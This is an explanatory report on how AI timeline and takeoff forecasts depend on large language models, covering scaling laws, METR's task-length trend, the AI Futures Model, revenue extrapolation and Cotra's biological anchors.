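# How AI timelines and takeoff forecasts depend on large language models

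## What it means for a forecast to assume large language models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from a stated starting level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two forecasters can agree that AGI will arrive in 2035 but disagree about takeoff speed, with one expecting ASI a few months later and the other expecting it in 2050.

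A timeline or takeoff forecast means little until the forecaster names the capability levels involved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and humans checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even two groups at Google DeepMind define AGI differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on non-physical tasks, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets it at median human performance. The second paper also defines ASI as a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years, so a takeoff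 from its AGI to its ASI spans a much larger gap in capability than most takeoffs do.

Most of the measurements behind AI timelines and takeoff forecasts come from large language models (LLMs), the kind of neural network inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Readers need some knowledge of how developers build LLMs to judge how much a forecast depends on them.

### How developers make a language model and measure its progress

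Training starts with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set at random. The developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. When the true next token gets a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. This stage is called pretraining, and the network's average prediction error is called the loss.

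Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) document the training sequence for an open model with 7 billion parameters in *Olmo Hybrid*. They pretrained it on up to 6 trillion tokens, continued with selected data in portions of 100 billion tokens, and then used another 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. In post-training, which comes next, the developer tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. When training ends, the developer freezes the parameters, so the model in use can reason at length and use tools but does not learn anything lasting from what it does.

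A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss to the resources spent. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, use the form

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no amount of training removes. The researcher estimates the remaining letters from many small training runs. A common approximation puts the compute at 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP). For the best split between a bigger model and more text, the curve reduces over a limited range to a simple power of compute. In Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, the exponent for ordinary LLMs is −0.0618, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13%.

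Loss measures how well a language model predicts text. Using it to forecast when a model could run a research project requires a further assumption about how loss translates into ability, a relationship that Sarma and colleagues call unclear.

Effective compute accounts for both hardware and better methods. A technique that reaches the same loss with half the operations doubles the effective compute of existing chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that tenfold lies at the low end of published estimates.

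### Three degrees of departure from today's systems

"What if AGI isn't an LLM?" can mean at least three things, which affect a forecast very differently. As a toy example, suppose AGI arrives when effective compute reaches 1,000 times today's level (an invented threshold). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes three years.

The smallest departure from today's LLMs is a new architecture that still learns by predicting text. Nearly all of today's LLMs use or build on the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba and xLSTM instead carry forward a summary of fixed size, so their computation grows in proportion to length. Text diffusion models usually keep the transformer but learn to fill in masked tokens in any order, which changes the training objective slightly.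 The training data is still human text, though, and researchers can still plot loss against compute.

Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones of the running-summary kind. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer tokens and hence 35% less compute. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and found that diffusion needs between 3 and 12.8 times the compute of an ordinary LLM, depending mainly on how many tokens the model fills in as one block. (An older way of scoring the same models gives 17.8.) In the toy forecast, these differences come to months:

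| Change of architecture | Compute needed for the same loss, ordinary LLM = 1 | Shift in the toy forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of attention and recurrence (Merrill and colleagues) | 0.65 | 2 months earlier |
| Diffusion, blocks of 4 tokens (Wang and colleagues) | 3.0 | 6 months later |
| Diffusion, blocks of 32 tokens (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8 | 11 months later |
| Diffusion over the full sequence (Wang and colleagues) | 12.8 | 13 months later |

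Even these shifts are probably too large. Developers don't have to adopt the more expensive method, and those who do will want something in return, such as the faster text generation that diffusion offers. The trend may already include the gain from the hybrid, because the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms consists largely of small changes like this one. A forecaster who adds the hybrid separately may count it twice. Hybrids are also no longer unusual, and Merrill and colleagues list several recent ones, with up to 9 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens.

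All of this holds only if the curves for different architectures are roughly parallel. If one fell more steeply, the gap would widen with scale and a fixed correction in months would be wrong. The evidence for parallel curves is decent. Wang and colleagues' exponents all lie between −0.0618 and −0.0659, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits one power-law form to ten architectures. Beck and colleagues, some of whom work at NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code, compared 672 training runs and found that xLSTM had a lower loss than transformers at equal compute across almost five orders of magnitude. They did not test performance on practical tasks. A possible exception is uniform diffusion, a variety of diffusion language model that might scale better than ordinary LLM training according to *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*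 (2025), though that paper's evidence comes from models of at most 570 million parameters. The evidence for parallel curves is also limited by scale, since Wang and colleagues fitted their curves only up to 10^20 FLOP, about 200,000 times less than the training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

A larger departure keeps the LLM and adds something it lacks, such as lasting memory or continual learning (learning from experience after release, as humans do). Most of the forecast's inputs remain valid, because the core still learns from text, chip prices don't change, and the record of past training runs still applies to the system being built. But the link between compute and ability may not hold, because adding a missing ingredient could suddenly improve performance at the same compute budget. A system that never stops learning also has no single finished training run, so a forecaster would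 have to decide how to count the compute it uses at work.

The third departure replaces the learning algorithm. Yann LeCun proposes systems that learn an abstract model of the world by observing it, without predicting tokens. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects what he calls brain-like AGI, with learning algorithms similar to the human brain's. He guesses that such a system could train from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train LLMs in 2022.

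With that guess, the toy forecast gives a date in the past. On this view, developers have had enough compute for years, and AGI has not arrived because nobody has found the algorithm. A compute curve can't predict when somebody will. Byrnes does not defend his number in that essay, and he bases it on contestable opinions about what the brain computes. But the point holds even if he is badly wrong. If the new algorithm needed a thousand times as much compute as an LLM, the forecaster would still have no curve linking its compute to its abilities, because there is no such system to measure yet.

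Byrnes's evidence that such curves differ does not fully support his conclusion. He cites the 2020 scaling-law paper, in which transformers and an older recurrent network, the LSTM, have different curves. Both networks learned by predicting text, so the comparison belongs with the mild cases above and cannot show how far the curves for a different learning algorithm would depart from the known ones.

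### Where forecasters state the assumption and where they leave it out

Shah and colleagues list "current paradigm continuation" as the first of five premises in their safety plan. This is the assumption that today's approach will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They say the premise would be false if progress stalled before AI became capable of severe harm, or if a new paradigm displaced the present one.

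They argue against a stall on the grounds that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven progress so far, can all plausibly keep growing at historical rates until about 2030, and will keep producing progress as they grow. They also argue that another approach is unlikely to displace the present one, because the present one has a head start in money and expertise, its continued success weakens the incentive to fund rivals, and no mature rival shows similar promise. They concede, however, that a cheaper paradigm becomes more attractive as frontier training becomes more expensive.

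A shift would hurt their plan more than a stall. After a stall, much of the research would lose relevance, but so would the danger it addresses. After a shift, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. Their argument about money works well against a rival that needs its own data centres and a trained workforce, but hardly at all against an algorithm that a small team could run on a gaming chip.

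Shah and colleagues define the paradigm as scaling up compute and data, using learning and search to exploit them, and improving the algorithms. This premise is therefore broader than "LLMs continue", and covers the Go-playing system AlphaGo as well as LLMs. Their examples of a break from the paradigm are systems that make minimal use of learning, and emulations of human brains. LeCun's world models would arguably fit the definition, and brain-like AGI might too. Yet much of their quantitative evidence, including the scaling laws for text, concerns LLMs specifically, so the premise could hold even if those numbers stopped applying.

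Genewein and colleagues define a paradigm shift more narrowly. They count memory, continual learning and Mamba-style architectures as evolutions of the current paradigm, and say some such evolutions will be necessary for human-level AGI. A true shift is more drastic, such as a completely new optimisation procedure or brain-inspired hardware, and they call forecasts beyond one "quite vacuous". Of the four routes from AGI to ASI that they examine, only scaling has a historical record to which anyone can fit a model. Their boundary is less clear for world models, which they describe both as a possible shift and as a direction for improving present systems. This makes sense if the distinction depends on whether the world model supplements text prediction or replaces it.

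More often the assumption goes unstated. Byrnes describes researchers who agree, when asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways before ASI, but who answer every other question about the future as if they won't. His impression, not based on a survey, is that probably over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to ASI. The assumption is easy to leave unstated, because a forecaster who extrapolates a trend from LLM data has assumed LLMs whether or not the write-up mentions them.

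### A test for each number in a forecast

Because the assumption is often implicit in a forecast's data, it helps to check the forecast input by input, asking whether each number would keep its value and its meaning for a system that did not learn by predicting human text. These are separate questions, as three common inputs show.

Chip prices pass on both counts. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and most of that growth came before LLMs existed. An operation also costs the same whatever algorithm it runs. But the price history of today's processors would be a poor guide if a new paradigm needed different hardware, such as analog or brain-inspired chips. Spending on chips does not pass on both counts. It has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and that growth could end if investors lost faith in LLMs, even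 if the price of an operation stayed the same.

The eight-month halving time for LLM training compute fails on both. Shah and colleagues take this estimate from a study of language-model pretraining between 2012 and 2023, which measured how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell. A system that does not predict text can't be scored on that measure of performance. Its algorithms may well improve too, but the estimate doesn't show how quickly.

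Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by humans sometime between 2026 and 2032. A new learning algorithm would not change how much text exists, but a system that learns from video or from its own actions would not be limited by that amount. A forecaster who kept the exhaustion date in the model would delay the predicted arrival of AGI because of a shortage that does not affect the system. The forecast would instead need an estimate of how fast the system can gather experience, which could be a tighter limit for a robot in the physical world.

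## Checking forecasts that extend trends in task length, benchmark scores and revenue

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to take a number that has grown steadily, extend the trend and read off the date when it reaches a target. Forecasters do this with the length of tasks that AI can complete, scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and AI companies' revenue. Of the three, task length has had the most influence. Nearly all the data on it come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the best-known model of AI timelines starts from METR's trend.

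### How METR measures task length

The method and results appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the group updates as it tests new models. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it work in many steps) on each task six times. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. One way to write such a curve is

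P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how sharply success falls. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If b = 1 it is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in an early measurement. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

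Every model in the series is a language model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR (2026) published the following doubling times in January, when it introduced a larger set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days |

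The recent figures depend partly on which tasks METR includes. With the older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Switching to the newer set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend between them steeper. The human data is also weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

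By early 2026 the best models were solving most of the suite, which made their horizons hard to measure precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy B. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as "nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

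METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

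### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

time to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

The calculation starts from a current horizon of 16 hours, the most the Time Horizon 1.1 suite can measure reliably, and uses a work-year of 2,000 hours as the target. The ratio is 125, or about 7 doublings. The last column repeats the calculation for 80% success, starting from Naam's figure of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It assumes that the 80% horizon doubles at the same pace, and METR finds the two trends very similar.

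| Doubling time | 16 to 2,000 hours, 50% success | Date, counting from May 2026 | 4 to 2,000 hours, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | January 2028 | 26 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 | 36 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | June 2030 | 63 months |

(Seven months is METR's rounding of 196 days, which is nearer six and a half. Without the rounding, 49 months becomes 45.)

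The choice of doubling time changes the answer by more than two years. The current horizon usually matters less because the formula takes its logarithm, so an error of a factor of two changes the answer by only one doubling time. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to cover 3.6 doublings, which take 11 months at the fastest rate and just over two years at the slowest.

The horizon that a forecast should extrapolate to is also uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, doesn't know whether automating an AI company's coding would take an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, which would take two and a half years if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or six years if it doubles every 7 months.

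METR warns that a 2,000-hour horizon on its tasks would not mean a 2,000-hour horizon on ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and its human testers have as little background knowledge as a new hire. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are contrived, that the human sample is small and biased, and that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

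Data from inside AI companies now give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on real work, three doublings below 16 hours. Starting the calculation at two hours would add a year if the horizon doubles every 4 months. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests) and 9 minutes for Google.

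Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at the same modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. This evidence supports METR's long-run pace on real work, at least when agents only need to succeed occasionally. It gives much less support to the 89-day pace or to any forecast that needs high reliability.

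### The same formula for a different kind of AI

A time horizon passes one of the two checks in the previous section because it keeps its meaning across learning algorithms. Any system that can use a computer can attempt METR's tasks. However, the suite could underestimate some systems' abilities. Each run gives the agent a fresh, self-contained task, so the results would reflect little of a system's ability to learn on the job over months, even if that were its main strength.

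The doubling time does not keep its value. It records how fast companies improved one language model after another, and a new kind of system would need three numbers of its own:

time to target = W + d × log2(target horizon / s)

Here W is the wait until the new system exists, s is the horizon it starts with, and d is its own doubling time. METR's data contain none of these values. In one invented example, the system appears in two years with a one-hour horizon that doubles every month, and it reaches 2,000 hours 35 months from now. In another, it appears at the same time with a one-minute horizon that doubles every seven months, and it reaches 2,000 hours almost 12 years from now. The existing trend gives no reason to think either example is more likely.

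### How the AI Futures Model uses the trend

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from Kokotajlo's group, replaced the model behind the group's widely read scenario, *AI 2027*. Its first half forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. An AI qualifies if the company, with no human coders and 5% of its computing power set aside to run the AI, would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The second half covers the takeoff that follows.

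The group extrapolates METR's 80% horizon as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecaster guesses what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the extrapolated curve gives the effective compute required to reach it. The model then estimates when a leading company will have that much effective compute, given its computing power, its staff and the help it gets from AI.

A toy model shows how changes in the growth of effective compute affect the forecast. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the horizon three times, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The horizon then doubles every 4 months, and the seven doublings take 28 months, as before. They would take 40 months if faltering investment or chip supply cut growth to fivefold a year, and 19 months if AI sped up research enough to raise it to thirtyfold.

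The curve can also bend upward by itself. The group reasons that some AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at a finite date, which an exponential never does. If each doubling in the toy version takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months and infinitely many take 40, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. The group calls this pattern superexponential.

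Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each ran the model with their own settings and then adjusted the result by judgment:

| Median date for the Automated Coder, as of December 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, model output | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, after adjustment | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's settings with exponential horizon growth | 2034 |
| The same, with the horizon doubling every 4 months | 2030 |
| Lifland, model output | late 2030 |
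| Lifland, after adjustment | mid-2032 |

Switching from a superexponential to an exponential curve delays Kokotajlo's forecast date by five years. He prefers the superexponential on theoretical grounds, but the historical data provide little support for it. METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, one type of superexponential curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

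The model's structure matters about as much as the data. With Lifland's settings, the new model puts a closely related milestone about five years later than the *AI 2027* model did. The group attributes about one of those years to new parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend. It attributes two years to a smaller effect from early research automation, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to counting the computing power that experiments need. The adjusted forecasts are also very wide, with Lifland's 10th percentile at mid-2027 and his 90th at 2085.

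The group has since moved its dates much earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher, the model's next milestone after the Automated Coder, was 2031. By November 2026, he thought the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz covers the group's November update in *Quickly, There's No Time* and disagrees about 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, though not far below.

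### Why the trend steepened, and how to allow for another change

Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that reinforcement learning explains the faster growth since 2024, because companies had begun to scale it up from a small base. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold and pay only 9% more in total. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average around the time reinforcement learning made up most of the training compute. He considered a superexponential curve a less likely explanation, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, which the theory doesn't predict.

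According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training now use at least as much compute as pretraining, so the slowdown should be under way. The newest evidence, from Anthropic, suggests that progress has sped up instead. METR spent 11 weeks at the company and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI's help with research.

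This finding prompted many of the November revisions, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones. Naam points out that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. One company's index is also weak evidence for a claim about the whole field.

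Whatever the cause, the slope changed by about a factor of two while the systems remained language models, and extending a single fitted line ignores the chance that it will change again. One remedy, which Kokotajlo mentions but does not work out, is to give each year some percentage chance of a new paradigm that changes the slope. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months and each year brings a 10% chance of a discovery that halves the doubling time. The seven doublings take 28 months without a discovery, and there is a 78% chance that none occurs in that time, so the median stays at 28 months. A discovery after one year would shorten the total to 20 months. Even with a 30% yearly chance, the median only falls to about 26 months, because many of the discoveries come too late to save much time.

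This method suits improvements to existing models because it assumes that the new paradigm starts at whatever horizon language models have reached by then. A system that started from scratch could begin far below that horizon, and one that learned very efficiently could jump far above it. The forecaster needs the separate formula with W, s and d for those cases.

### Benchmark indices and revenue

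The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasters use the index to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured. Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five points on the index. By that rule, the nine doublings from 4 hours to 2,000 hours would correspond to a gain of about 45 points.

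Like a time horizon, the index is meaningful for any system that can take the tests. The five-point rule applies less widely because it comes from language models with broadly similar strengths. Even language models differ enough to matter. GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1 but a lower score on software engineering (164 against 167), the kind of task METR uses. A system that learned quickly but was trained on little text could depart from the rule by much more.

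Revenue extrapolation sidesteps capability altogether. The AI Futures Project takes revenue of about $20 billion for the leading AI companies in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year, and asks when it would reach $100 trillion, a sum that would make up most of the world economy. The calculation is

log(100 trillion / 20 billion) / log(4.1) ≈ 6 years

which gives the end of 2031. If revenue merely doubled each year it would take a little over 12 years, until early 2038. The group gives this method some weight but trusts it less than its model, since revenue trends change often and nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI.

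Revenue can be compared across different kinds of AI, but its growth rate reflects sales of language models. A different kind of AI would earn nothing until someone sold a product based on it. If Steven Byrnes is right that a small team could train brain-like AGI on very little hardware, that AGI might arrive with no revenue history. The revenue of language-model companies would then give no warning, and might even be falling if customers had lost interest in their products.

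### What earlier changes of method show

The best argument for extending these trends anyway is that they have already continued through a change of method. In 2024 and 2025 the main source of gains moved from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) calls this a small paradigm shift and notes that METR's time horizons looked surprisingly smooth throughout. Its explanation is that individual improvements come and go but average out, as they seem to in other industries.

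A forecast from early 2025 shows why trends based on release dates can hold through such a shift more easily than trends based on compute. To predict benchmark scores, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Chatbot Arena rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score. In tests on past data from 38 models, the typical error was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.197 when they used training compute instead of release date.

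They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and that agents with a simple setup would solve 54%. They warned that these figures might be too low. Their method ignored the extra computation that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use while answering. Their measure of training compute covered only pretraining, so it left out more of what was driving progress as companies shifted spending to later stages. Using a model's release date as the predictor would include the effects of every kind of improvement, but it can't show when one source of improvement will run out or another will appear.

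Redwood Research wrote in May 2025, and METR's later fit weakens the claim that the trend is smooth. The fit shows the horizon doubling more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period. The shift caused no sudden jump, but it probably changed the slope, which matters more for a forecast several years ahead.

The trend also reflects a selection effect, because METR concentrates on leading public models and a new method enters the record only after it has become competitive. Reinforcement learning was competitive at once because developers applied it to models that could already write and program. A replacement for language models might instead perform well below the leaders for years, and so not appear in the trend, before overtaking them. The trend among leading models would look smooth in the years before this happened, just as it would if it never happened.

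The record supports extrapolating across new architectures and additions to existing models, with an allowance for a change in slope. It gives very little support for extrapolating across a change of learning algorithm, because the series contains no example of one. When METR extrapolated its trend only six months ahead in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it still said it could not rule out a break, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough.

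The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend can be trusted to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The horizon series goes back to 2019, so in late 2026 the long-run trend can be extended by roughly seven years. The faster trend dates only from 2024, so it can be extended by less than three. The 20- and 28-month forecasts fall within that limit, but a forecast that extends the faster trend to the mid-2030s does not.

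These trends could still help forecast when AGI will arrive, even if it isn't a language model. Kokotajlo thinks that scaled-up versions of current systems could plausibly automate almost all AI research, and he expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after research speeds up. If he is right, the Automated Coder date matters even to someone who thinks language models will never become AGI. His view depends on whether language models can find new paradigms, and choosing a research direction takes the sort of open-ended judgment at which they were weak in METR's November tests.

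## Estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs

Extending a trend in results only works for systems that already produce results. An older kind of forecast starts from computing power instead. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train AGI, and then works out when a developer could afford that much:

affordable computation = budget × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms since the base year

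AGI becomes possible in the year when this product reaches the requirement. Most forecasters estimate the requirement from biology, because the human brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence. Most published requirements also depend on data about neural networks, and one depends entirely on language models. They may therefore be less useful than purely biological estimates to anyone who expects AGI to come from something other than a language model.

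### From running a brain to training one

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, and predicted that AGI would arrive roughly when computers matched it. That is the computing power needed to run a mind, and computers passed that level years ago. In his review *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10^17 operations per second, ten times what a human-level AI should need by the estimate he is reviewing. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. According to Alexander, a computer of the size that runs GPT-3 would take tens to hundreds of years to train it.

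Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI (TAI). Cotra associates TAI with world economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE get their compute requirement from the same method, but they also account for the help AI gives to research before it can do all of it. Both models split research into tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full automation takes 10^36 FLOP and the gap is a factor of 10,000. AI would then do 20% of the tasks at 10^32 FLOP, and its work would speed up progress toward full automation.

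Most of the dates below come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The exception is Cotra's revision, which she published in 2022.

| Forecast | Original date for AGI or TAI | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | 2040 (revised in 1999) |
| Kurzweil and Legg, about 2000 | late 2020s | |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | 2040 | late 2020s or early 2030s, with newer data |
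| GATE | 2034 | |

The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good track record, though it's early to say so. The only date in the table that has passed is Moravec's 2010, and it was wrong. The others look good mainly because many people now expect AGI around then.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra built six estimates of the training requirement and gave each a probability. Four of them use the formula

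training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and allows ten times as much for a machine, because she expects human-designed systems to be less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, and Cotra uses that ratio to estimate P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

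The number of data points is K × P^α, where K and α come from experiments on how much more data larger networks need, and α is about 0.8. The effective horizon, H, is the amount of experience in one data point. Predicting the next word gives feedback within about a second, but a skill whose results show only after a year needs a year of experience for each data point.

With H at 32 seconds, Cotra's median is 10^31 FLOP. Dividing that by F and H gives about 3 × 10^13 data points. If each data point took a year instead of 32 seconds, the total compute would be a million times larger, which accounts for most of the gap between this median and her long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP.

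| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's probability | Uses neural-network scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | only in an adjustment |
| Network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% | yes |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | yes |
| Network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | yes |
| Network, long horizon (about 1 year) | 10^38 | 15% | yes |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | no |

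She assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. Three quarters of the probability is therefore on anchors that rely on the scaling behaviour of neural networks. For a system that learns in another way, F would keep its meaning, but K and α might not have the same values or any clear meaning.

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her models, a developer spends a share q of the training data on the shortest skills, the same share of what remains on the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The value of q is a guess, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the compute requirement by about 150,000.

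Language models have since provided some evidence for the view, which researchers had suggested to Cotra, that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute needed. Pretraining on next-token prediction, followed by further tuning, has produced systems that complete tasks several hours long. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the compute now goes to the later stages of training, which often involve longer tasks. It also has little bearing on systems that don't start by learning to predict text.

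The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched among compact genomes, not among all possible brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design a network so compact, since it would need over a million times fewer parameters for the same amount of computation. She tests the anchor against mice, which have about as much DNA as humans. By this reasoning, a mouse-sized model that learns new games within an hour should have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one.

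The evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation going on in animal brains at any moment. Cotra assumes 10^21 creatures with nervous systems like a tiny worm's, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. This leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, but researchers could reduce the total by using smaller populations and clearer signals of success than nature did. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, used about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than one second of evolution by these figures. If AI were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

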